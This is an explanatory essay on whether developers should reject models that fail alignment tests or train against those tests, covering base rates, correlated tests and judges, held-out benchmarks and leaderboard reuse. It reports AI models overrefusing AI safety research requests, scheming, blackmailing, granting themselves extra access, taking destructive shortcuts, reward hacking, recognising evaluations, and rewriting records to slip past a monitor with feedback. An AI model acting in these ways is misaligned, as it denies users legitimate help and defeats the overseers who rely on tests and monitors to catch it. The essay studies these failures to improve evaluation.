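Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, and only 10% of them work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. However, the test is easy to circumvent, because for any misaligned model that fails, another misaligned model with almost the same weights passes.

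If the developer penalises models during training for failing the test, training will probably find a nearby model that passes but is still misaligned. Almost every model would then pass, and only about 10% would be aligned, the same as with no test. This part of the argument is an intuition, because nobody can be sure what path training would take.

The developer could instead save the test until training is over, discard any model that fails, and try another idea at random. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs 5.6 attempts on average to get a model that passes.

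Training on an alignment test helps misaligned models pass it, while using the test only to reject models leaves each model unchanged. Similarly, someone who wants to give a prize to a French speaker could ask strangers to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed would probably speak French. But if they advertised the prize and the sentence in advance, anyone could look up the translation.

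A pass mark also applies limited selection pressure. If 18% of models pass, the distribution of accepted models diverges from that of all candidates by ln(1/0.18), or 1.7 nats, however many models the developer rejects. Keeping the best of 100 produces a divergence of 3.6 nats.

The argument was a reply to the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only stop development or train against the detector. Even under this argument, rejecting models that fail the test may not be enough. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. For example, with pass rates of 90% and 45%, the developer would need only 2.2 attempts on average to get a pass, so the test would cause little delay and provide very little evidence of alignment.

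### Training ideas that fail together

The 50% figure assumes that the developer draws each idea independently from a list with a known success rate. In practice, many of the ideas come from the same people, or from people who read each other's work, and two training runs may differ only in a few settings. If one idea fails because of a mistaken belief about how models learn, others may fail for the same reason.

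Suppose alignment is equally likely to be manageable, with 20% of the ideas working, or beyond current methods, with none working. The average success rate is still 10%. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a model that passes in either case, because 10% of misaligned models pass. If 20% of the ideas work, 69% of the models that pass are aligned, and if none work, all the models that pass are misaligned. The overall chance that the accepted model is aligned falls from 50% to 35%.

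The number of earlier failures also affects how likely a passing model is to be aligned. In this example, a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned, but one that passes on the eleventh has only a 19% chance, because ten failures suggest that nothing on the list works. Anyone judging the model therefore needs to know how many others the developer rejected.

A developer can also learn from the failures. One response to the argument recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to find out which training methods work and discard the rest, instead of repeatedly drawing from the same list. This uses the information better, but it makes the search adaptive.

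### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The original argument includes the concession that developers search adaptively and usually try to get the highest score they can, not just a pass. Its answer is that overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data. The experiments with image classifiers support this for tests with correct labels. But an alignment test, like an LLM judge, can have blind spots that a search may find.

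The response offers a way to compare the two approaches, using Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned)/P(pass | misaligned)

The odds before the test, or base-rate odds, are the ratio of aligned to misaligned models that a training method produces. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass indicates alignment. In the original example, the base-rate odds are 1/9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even.

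Changing how a developer trains or searches can alter either factor. If repeated iteration lets 30% of misaligned models pass instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio falls to 3, and a passing model's chance of being aligned falls from 50% to 25%. The developer could easily mistake this for progress, because getting a passing model now takes 2.8 attempts on average instead of 5.6.

| Situation | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
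|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test kept back | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Iteration weakens the test | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Iteration weakens the test but improves the models | 25% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Training on the test makes everything pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Training on the test makes everything pass and greatly improves the models | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The third row is the break-even point. If iteration weakens the test this much, iteration has to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 25% to make up for it. The last row shows that training on a test can work better than keeping it back. But the test then provides no evidence about the finished model, so the developer would have to know from some other source that the training had worked.

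Training on a test could improve the models in this way if it shapes their values early, when they may be too weak to pass the test dishonestly. If values tend to persist once formed, early training towards good behaviour could have a lasting benefit, whereas the same training later might only teach the model to hide its aims. The response therefore suggests that a developer who prefers rejection should consider doing it earlier in training, while the test still works.

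*When should we train against a scheming monitor* considers a similar choice for models that scheme, or secretly work against their developers. Once a monitor detects scheming, training against the monitor may remove the motive to scheme, or may favour deception that the monitor can't detect. The post weighs this risk against the benefit of training that generalises. Leaving the behaviour alone also has a drawback, because the developer then has a model it knows to be misaligned.

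In the worst case, misaligned models are more likely to pass the test than aligned ones. This could happen if the test penalises models for confessing mistakes, because a mostly aligned model would admit its mistakes while a deceptive one would not. If 10% of trained models were aligned, and half of the aligned models and 90% of the misaligned ones passed, a model that passed would have only about a 6% chance of being aligned, so the developer would do better to keep the first model it trained.

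Rejecting models is also expensive when each one costs a lot to train. In the original example, a developer with enough money for three runs has a 55% chance that all three fail. Each failed model has only about a 1% chance of being aligned. The developer may still be under commercial pressure to release one, and the kept-back test helps only if the developer is prepared to act on a failure.

### Combining several tests

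A second test can make passing much stronger evidence of alignment. If two tests are each right 90% of the time and err independently, 81% of aligned models and 1% of misaligned ones pass both, which raises the likelihood ratio from 9 to 81. If 10% of candidate models are aligned, a model that passes both tests has a 90% chance of being aligned, and the developer would need about 11 attempts on average to find one that passes both.

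If both tests pass the same misaligned models and fail the same aligned ones, the second test adds nothing, and the chance that a model passing both is aligned stays at 50%. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, and errors on aligned models are independent, that chance is about 64%. LLM judges often share errors, so a developer shouldn't assume that two automated tests are independent just because they use different prompts.

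Models' ability to recognise tests is a more serious cause of error shared across tests. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. A misaligned model with this ability could behave well on every test it recognises. Rejecting models that fail doesn't create the ability, but it favours misaligned models that have it, because those without it are more likely to fail.

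More capable models may be better at recognising tests, so the share of misaligned models that pass could rise even if developers never iterate against the test. In its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it ran most of its important evaluations both normally and with an intervention meant to suppress the model's belief that it was being tested. It says it also used its real coding tools and scenarios based on internal use. These measures should help, but it's hard to know how many tests a model still recognises.

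### How Anthropic uses its alignment tests

Developers can use alignment tests to choose among snapshots (also called checkpoints), to decide what to change in training, or only to assess the final model. The difference matters, but outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these a company does, as a 2025 dispute about Claude Opus 4 shows.

Critics took that model's system card, the document describing its safety tests, to mean that its developers had run the same evaluations on many snapshots and adjusted the training until most of them passed. An outside evaluator had advised against releasing an early snapshot because it schemed so often, but hadn't tested the final version. With such a procedure, a released model would pass whether its developers had fixed the problem or had only found a version that hid it.

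Anthropic staff replied that this description was inaccurate. They said they had mostly searched for new ways to make the model misbehave, rather than reusing fixed tests, and didn't think they had iterated very hard against the assessment. They had avoided training directly on examples like the model's blackmail scenarios because they didn't understand why the behaviour occurred. But they agreed that a developer would face many of the same problems if it kept making changes until its best testers could no longer find misbehaviour.

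In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train directly on its alignment audits or monitors but does act on their findings, so the results influence training indirectly. It also acknowledges that iterating frequently against evaluations could cause overfitting similar to what training on them would cause.

To limit this, the company divides its evidence much as machine learning researchers divide data into training, validation and test sets:

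1. Audits and monitoring form an outer layer, which developers don't train on or iterate against while working on a fix.
2. When the outer layer reveals a problem, they build a simple, fixed evaluation that recreates it, and try out fixes on that.
3. The training data for the fix comes from a third source, different from both.

For example, its models had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Researchers traced this to an imbalance in existing training data, which made the models refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They corrected the imbalance without training on any AI safety research requests. Because the fix didn't teach the models how to handle the test questions, an improvement on those questions is better evidence that the fix addressed the cause.

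Fixes of this kind can be slow. Anthropic spent several months on measures against blackmail and says it has deliberately left some other issues, including whistleblowing, unaddressed because it hasn't analysed their causes well enough. This keeps the tests informative but leaves known problems in the models.

In early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself extra access or took destructive shortcuts. The company then added training environments that penalised such behaviour. It developed them without iterating against any evaluation, and deliberately made them unlike its tests. This is a sensible way to make misbehaviour less common while doing little to weaken the tests' ability to distinguish models that misbehave from those that don't.

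Developers still use the outer layer more than once. When an audit finds a fault, they change the training and run a similar audit on a later model. Each round can teach them something about which changes lead to a pass. In its account of the procedure, Anthropic doesn't give the number of rounds or estimate how much accuracy the audits have lost, though it redacted some details. It also doesn't say whether alignment scores helped it decide which snapshot to release.

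The earlier report on Opus 4.6 relies heavily on new scenarios that the auditing system generates for each run, which prevents the model from memorising particular tests. But the system may still miss the same problems each time it writes and grades scenarios. Anthropic says it trained on separate data about sycophancy but not on data about the most serious kinds of sabotage that it tests for. A good result on sabotage is therefore less likely to reflect narrow training than a good result on sycophancy.

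The company also rejected part of a training run at least once. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), it saw signs in February 2026 that Mythos Preview was exploiting flaws in its training tasks to earn rewards, and went back to a version from three days earlier. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found exploitable rewards, broken tasks or other faults in more than 10% of the environments in use. Going back to an earlier version is close to the rejection that the original argument recommends, and repairing the environments should improve the base rate.

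Even reports that assess risk can influence later training. Anthropic acknowledges that an earlier pilot report, reviewed by METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems) and an internal team, contributed to changes meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Developers should learn from safety reviews, but the next review then assesses models that the previous one influenced.

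### How much of the case rests on the test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four reasons to think its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Three concern the base rate in Bayes' rule: experience with previous models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, and the training processes the company actually used. The fourth is its alignment assessment. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cited the report to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was still low.

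If few models are misaligned, even a mediocre test can leave a developer fairly confident. For example, if 95% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has a 97% chance of being aligned. Almost all of this confidence comes from the 95% base rate. But developers estimate that rate partly from similar tests on previous models, so a blind spot that has existed for years could make both the base rate and the test look better than they are. Evidence from real use reduces this problem if misalignment would have been visible there.

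Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has examined the claim that the assessment of Mythos Preview would probably have detected coherent misalignment. It calls the chance of detection the assessment's reliability, which corresponds to the share of misaligned models that fail. It also thinks such assessments aren't yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That reason would weaken as models became more capable, and the test's accuracy would then matter much more.

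### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has used measurements of behaviour both in training GPT-5 and in deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Astra decision is closer to the original argument, but OpenAI now knows how that model failed and will presumably use that knowledge when training its successors.

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a broader move towards internal evaluations that developers can use throughout a model's development, and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies setting them up. Google DeepMind combines automated safety evaluations with red-teaming, where specialists try to get around a model's safeguards. Evaluating throughout development lets a company find and fix problems early, but this alone doesn't show whether the company keeps any tests separate from that process.

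### Signals that reached training by accident

Developers can also train on a signal they meant to keep back for testing, such as a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers. Researchers often check this reasoning for bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises it, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour.

Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company was unsure how much the error had changed the final model's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it.

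Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that developers can accidentally apply training pressure to many properties they intended to hold out, and that their evaluations could then badly mislead them. It also credits Anthropic with reporting the problem openly.

OpenAI made a similar mistake and published an investigation. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused about deploying the affected models. It also gives a tentative 3% chance that the training taught the models to stop mentioning misaligned goals or other worrying things in their reasoning. These are one reviewer's estimates, but they show how an accident can reduce confidence in a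 test without making the test worthless.

### Measuring what iteration does to a test

How long a held-back test stays useful depends largely on how quickly iteration weakens it. Anthropic measured a related effect when it tested a monitor for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. The monitor detected about 90% of the kinds of reward hacking in the trial often enough to raise a serious alarm. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of reliably detected hacks to make them less conspicuous. None avoided a serious alarm after a single attempt, but about 40% did after repeated attempts with feedback from the monitor.

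If iteration weakened the test in the original example by the same proportion, 46% of misaligned models would pass instead of 10%, and a passing model would have an 18% chance of being aligned. These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary development, because the rewriting model was trying to fool the monitor. Anthropic considers the repeated attempts unrealistically adversarial, since it doesn't train against this monitor. The trial also tested edited records, not new models. Still, it shows that a detector can hold up against a single attempt to fool it and do much worse against repeated attempts guided by feedback.

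Anthropic's automated researchers provide less direct but more encouraging evidence, because many of their fixes also worked on tests that had not been used to guide the search. Anthropic notes, however, that such evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in real use.

No published experiment seems to directly measure how much accuracy an alignment test loses as developers iterate against it. A developer could measure this by training a set of models with known faults, such as sycophancy or sabotage that appears only in certain situations, and recording how many the test catches. One team would then try to fix the faults using only that test's results, while another team, with full knowledge of the faults, checked which ones remained. If the test missed 10% of the faulty models at the start but 30% of those still faulty at the end, the increase would show how much accuracy it had lost.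 The developer could also run several other tests on the same models to see whether those tests had become less accurate too.

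## Fresh test items, limited feedback and honest reporting

Developers who iterate against a test can exploit both its blind spots and chance results on its particular items. Chance is the easier problem because gains that come from it disappear when the items change, and there is good theory on how many items a team needs to guard against it.

### Unseen tests in Tülu 3

Tülu 3, a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, is an early open example of keeping some tests unseen. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) divided their benchmarks into a development suite, which guided their choices, and an unseen suite, which they used only to evaluate finished models.

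| Skill | Development tests | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Following instructions | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

The team did not look at the unseen scores during development, so that it could later check how much its choices of data mix, algorithm and hyperparameters had overfitted to the development tests. In the last stage of training the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, the team evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that did best overall on MATH and IFEval. Its scores on those two tests are probably partly due to luck. Its scores on DeepMind Mathematics and IFEval-OOD don't have this problem, because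 the team didn't use them to make any choices.

A different test of the same skill can reveal more than new items from the same test would. A model might learn to satisfy the kinds of instructions in IFEval without getting better at following instructions in general, and new IFEval items would not expose this.

However, a model can score lower on an unseen test simply because the test is harder or its prompts are worded differently. When Lambert and colleagues tried two prompt formats for DeepMind Mathematics on older models, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.2% with one and 54.7% with the other. Checking whether the changes that raised development scores also raised unseen scores is therefore more informative than comparing the two scores directly. The team had no unseen safety tests, so it could not make this check for safety.

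Several of the 2026 projects described earlier also held out data, including PragReST, the Quran-recitation matcher and Anthropic's automated researchers. Anthropic's unseen benchmarks stopped being independent tests once the team used them to choose among the leading methods.

### How a held-out set gets used up

A held-out score is unbiased only as long as no decision depends on it. Suppose a team has 400 hidden questions with an answer key and will release its model if the model answers at least 82% of them correctly. The model's true accuracy is 80%, and the standard error is 2 points, so it has a 16% chance of passing by luck. If it fails, the team revises it and tests a new version that is no better.

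If each version's luck is independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of ten versions will pass. The version that passes will score about 83% on average, although its true accuracy is 80%. Real versions resemble each other and share some of their luck, so the chance of a false pass would be lower. Trying again after each failure makes a pass weaker evidence of true accuracy, even if the team learns only whether each version passed and never sees a question or an exact score.

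The simplest remedy is to use new questions for each attempt and move the old ones into the development set. This requires many questions. A team with 1,200 questions could run one test with a standard error of 1.2 points, or split them into three tests with a standard error of 2 points each. The new questions also need to be as hard as the old ones, which Recht and colleagues found difficult when they rebuilt ImageNet's test set. Some public benchmarks, such as LiveBench, replace questions regularly, but developers can still overfit to the current set between updates.

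### Answering from the hidden data only when necessary

A team can reuse hidden items more safely if it learns less from them each time. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a method called the reusable holdout, which works like this:

1. The team asks for a candidate's score.
2. A program calculates the score on the development items, which the team can inspect freely, and on the hidden items.
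3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the development score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with a little random noise added.

Suppose the threshold is 2 points. If a candidate scores 84% on the development items and 83.2% on the hidden ones, the team sees 84% and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If a candidate scores 90% and 83%, the team might see 83.4%, a sign that most of the apparent improvement was overfitting.

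The program also adds noise to the threshold. The noise keeps any single hidden item from having much influence on an answer, so the team can't gradually work out which items a candidate gets right. This is the idea behind differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing anyone's personal data.

For a given accuracy, the number of hidden items needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of times the two scores disagree, but only with the logarithm of the number of questions the team asks. After a set number of disagreements, the team needs new hidden items. The method therefore suits a team that seldom overfits and wants to know when it has.

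### The Ladder

Competition organisers have a simpler task, because a leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. With a step of one point, six submissions might produce these results:

| Submission | Score on hidden items | Published best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
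| 2 | 80.6% | 80% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 80% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 81% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 81% |
| 6 | 82.4% | 82% |

Contestants never find out that the second submission did slightly better than the first, or that the third did worse. The published score can rise at most 100 times on a scale of 0 to 100, however many models they submit, so they can learn only a limited amount about the hidden items from it.

A simple attack shows why small differences in score matter. Suppose a test has 2,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 400 sets of random answers. About half of the sets will score slightly above 50%. The contestant keeps those and answers each question with their majority vote. The combined answers will score about 60% on the test, even though all the submissions were random. On the Ladder, hardly any of the 400 submissions would change the published score, so the contestant wouldn't know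 which ones to keep.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on submissions from a real Kaggle competition and found that it remained useful to contestants while resisting attacks of this kind. Its guarantee weakens if one contestant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the number of test items needed at roughly M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts and ε is the error the organisers will accept. Ten accounts would require about ten times as many items as one, and halving the error would require about eight times as many.

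The Ladder may also help explain why reusing classifier benchmarks has done so little harm. Researchers who respond only to convincing improvements act much as they would if the benchmark used the Ladder, even when they can see every score.

### Leaderboards with many kinds of winner

This explanation assumes everyone agrees on what counts as best. Teams now compare models on mathematics, coding, safety, cost and much else, and users weight these criteria differently. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied leaderboards that track the best model under every possible weighting.

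For example, suppose model A gets 10% of questions wrong on one task and 90% wrong on another. Model B gets 40% wrong on both, and model C gets 90% wrong on the first task and 10% on the second. If both tasks count equally, A and C average 50% errors and B averages 40%, so adding C after B doesn't change the leaderboard. But for a user who cares only about the second task, C beats the record by 30 points. A leaderboard that serves this user must report C's result, and doing so reveals more about the hidden items.

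With more criteria, many more submissions can be best at something. The number of models that can set clear records, one after another, can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Each new record may include some luck that a developer can exploit.

Allouah and Duchi proved that this leads to a phase transition, a change in how the required test set size grows. For any fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a certain multiple of that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32. The Ladder's approach then loses its main advantage, because the leaderboard needs about as much data as one that reports every score accurately.

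These results concern the worst case and leave the constants unspecified, so they don't establish how many criteria a real leaderboard can safely have. They do show that publishing only the winner's name doesn't remove the square-root penalty. Limiting which weightings the leaderboard supports helps more. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the penalty reaches the square-root level only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

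### An attack on four LLM benchmarks

The researchers tested the danger on saved results from four benchmarks. They chose two language models that made different mistakes and built thousands of routers, each of which randomly assigned every question to one of the two models. They submitted the routers, kept those that did well according to the feedback, and built a final router that sent each question to the model most of the kept routers had chosen for it. This is a version of the majority-vote attack in which the votes are for one of two models instead of for yes or no.

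They compared two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback revealed a router's overall score only when it set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile, across 250 trials, of the largest difference between the published best score and the best score on held-out items. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

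| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto (points) | Score gap, scalar (points) | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Pareto feedback made the published scores less accurate and the attack more successful on all four benchmarks. On Open LLM, it revealed the results of about 1,800 random routers per trial, compared with about two under scalar feedback. No final router ranked first on the held-out items.

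Scalar feedback also produced many false winners, but it is a weaker safeguard than a true Ladder because it reported every record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% under scalar feedback, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% under Pareto feedback. A larger margin reduces the rate further but also hides genuine improvements.

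This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and the researchers leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But many teams have this kind of feedback. Lambert and colleagues had separate scores for a dozen development tests. Some runs of their 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on GSM8K and 84.8% on IFEval, compared with 87.6% and 82.4% for the released model, but those runs tended to do worse on other tests. A team that decides how much each test matters after seeing the results has many possible winners to choose from, so it is safer to set each test's weight beforehand.

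### Estimating a score after the search

A team that has already searched freely can still try to report an honest score using SIREN, a procedure from Zhang and colleagues. SIREN begins when the search ends and needs a pool of test items that the search did not use.

1. The team freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. It randomly divides the test items into two halves and scores every candidate on the first half.
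3. It turns these scores into weights, giving higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. It scores the candidates on the second half and takes the weighted average.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.

A candidate with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), so a smaller τ favours the highest-scoring candidates more strongly. To calculate a confidence interval, the team doesn't need to repeat the search; it gives the test items random weights thousands of times and measures how much the estimate varies.

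In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, the ordinary method of reporting the winner's score overstated the true value by 4.29 points. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high. SIREN's intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

The results on real models need more careful reading. The researchers compared 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and budget on MMLU-Pro's mathematics and law questions. SIREN's estimates differed from the reference value by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 1.85 points for the winner's observed score. In 167 cases, SIREN also correctly showed whether tuning had improved on the default prompt, while the winner's score did so in 109.

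Most of that advantage comes from the choice of reference. With scores between 0 and 1 and τ set to 1, a prompt that scores 40% gets a weight of 52.5% against one that scores 30%, so the reference value is close to that of a random pick from the shortlist. A team that intends to deploy the top prompt needs an estimate of that prompt's own score instead. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with a target that matched its way of choosing, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the right answer about tuning in 165 cases.

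That comparison treats each prompt's score on the observed items as its true accuracy, so it can't detect luck already in those items. When the researchers chose and scored prompts on separate halves, the winner's lead shrank by 0.7 to 0.9 points, so the real overstatement was probably larger than 0.22.

SIREN also treats the shortlist as fixed, so it doesn't estimate how well the same search would do if the team repeated it. The researchers tried to measure this by repeating a search on five new development samples. The results for SIREN's reporting rule and for the prompts the searches returned differed by 0.47 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from −2.98 to +1.89, too wide to show that they were equivalent.

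When a team has one chosen model to release, the simplest approach is still to score it once on items the team didn't use to choose it. SIREN is more useful when items are scarce, or when the team wants to compare several tuned systems and needs intervals that account for the selection.

### Reporting a set of possible winners

A leaderboard's readers usually want to know which model is best, but separate confidence intervals for each model don't show this. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) measured how often the reported leader was the best model. On data calibrated to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the leader was the best in only 0 to 58% of cases when the prompts were resampled, depending on the benchmark.

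The paper proposes reporting a set of models that contains the best one with 95% confidence. It adapts a statistical method called multiple comparisons with the best. This method removes a model from the set only if another beats it by more than chance could explain, after allowing for the number of models compared. On six leaderboard tasks, these sets contained the best model at least 95% of the time, but they held between 8 and 35 models. A simulation of Chatbot Arena showed the same instability in rankings from paired votes.

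The imagined support team could have used this method in its first week. Its best checkpoint scored 7.2, and the best from another data mix scored 7.0. If the difference between their grades on a question has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the average difference over 400 questions is 0.075. The 0.2-point lead would pass an ordinary significance test, but the team compared forty checkpoints. A simple correction for comparing the best checkpoint with the other 39 raises the required lead to about 0.23 points, so both data mixes would stay in the set.

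The team could then choose between them for another reason, such as cost, or write more questions and test again. Either would be better than treating a narrow lead as conclusive, though a set of 35 models is little help to someone who has to pick one.

### Correct estimates of a biased score

The MMLU-Pro questions used to test SIREN have answer keys. If an LLM judge does the scoring instead, these methods estimate the score the judge would give on new items, which still reflects the judge's preferences.

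The reusable holdout can't detect a judge's preference for long answers, because the preference raises the development and hidden scores equally, so the two still agree. On the Ladder, a candidate that only writes longer answers can beat the previous best score by the required margin. SIREN separates the items used to choose a candidate from the items used to evaluate it, but the same judge grades both. Unseen tests help guard against the judge's preferences only when something other than that judge scores them, as answer keys do for most of Tülu 3's unseen suite.

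More data can make the wrong choice look more certain. Suppose candidate A's answers are really 0.1 points better than B's, but the judge adds 0.2 points to B's grades because B's answers are longer. With 400 questions, B's apparent lead of 0.1 points is only 1.3 standard errors, so both candidates stay in the set of possible winners. With 10,000 questions, the lead is 6.7 standard errors, so the method would remove A.

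## Held-out judges, rotation and human checks

A judge with different preferences can reveal some of the overfitting that new questions don't reveal. A team can use one at the end, average scores from several judges throughout, rotate between judges, or ask people to judge. These approaches help only to the extent that the additional judges make different mistakes from the first.

### What a second judge can detect

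In the worked example, choosing the best of 27 candidates added 2.67 points of quality and 2.67 of taste, so the judge reported a gain of 5.33 points on fresh items. Suppose the team then consults a held-out judge. Its taste varies just as much from candidate to candidate, and has a correlation of 0.6 with the first judge's taste. On average, it overrates the winner by 0.6 times as much:

gain reported by the held-out judge = 2.67 + 0.6 × 2.67 = 4.27 points

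That is closer to the truth but still 1.60 points too high. With a correlation of 0.9, the held-out judge would give 5.07 points, almost the same as scoring with the first judge again. It would give the true 2.67 only if the two judges' tastes were uncorrelated.

The gap between the two reports is 1.07 points, which is the first judge's 2.67 points of taste multiplied by 1 − 0.6. A team that knew the correlation could calculate the taste from the gap. A team that didn't know it couldn't tell whether a small gap meant that it had barely overfitted or that the two judges had similar tastes.

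After a long search, the held-out judge can also badly overstate the improvement. In the earlier example where improvements in quality soon ran out, ten rounds added about 2.2 points of quality and 20 of taste. The held-out judge's score would rise by about 14 points.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Part of this agreement is probably because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did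 accurate models from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers as the answer key for the others. When a model made the same mistake as its judge, its answer counted as correct, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The multiple-choice answers showed how alike each judge and model were:

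similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, so two models don't count as similar merely because both are usually right. The judges' marks correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. This is partly because better models also resemble capable judges more, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

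Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They concluded that using a different language model as the judge isn't enough to avoid the bias.

Recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers and measured the correlation ρ between their errors. They converted it into an effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would provide as much information as the n real ones:

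effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Judges (400 pairs from RewardBench) | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

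GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the leading models, choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. It was 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. A small model may therefore give a useful second opinion, but it makes far more mistakes.

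In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above about 2.6. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. Asking one model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for groups made up of copies of one Qwen model.

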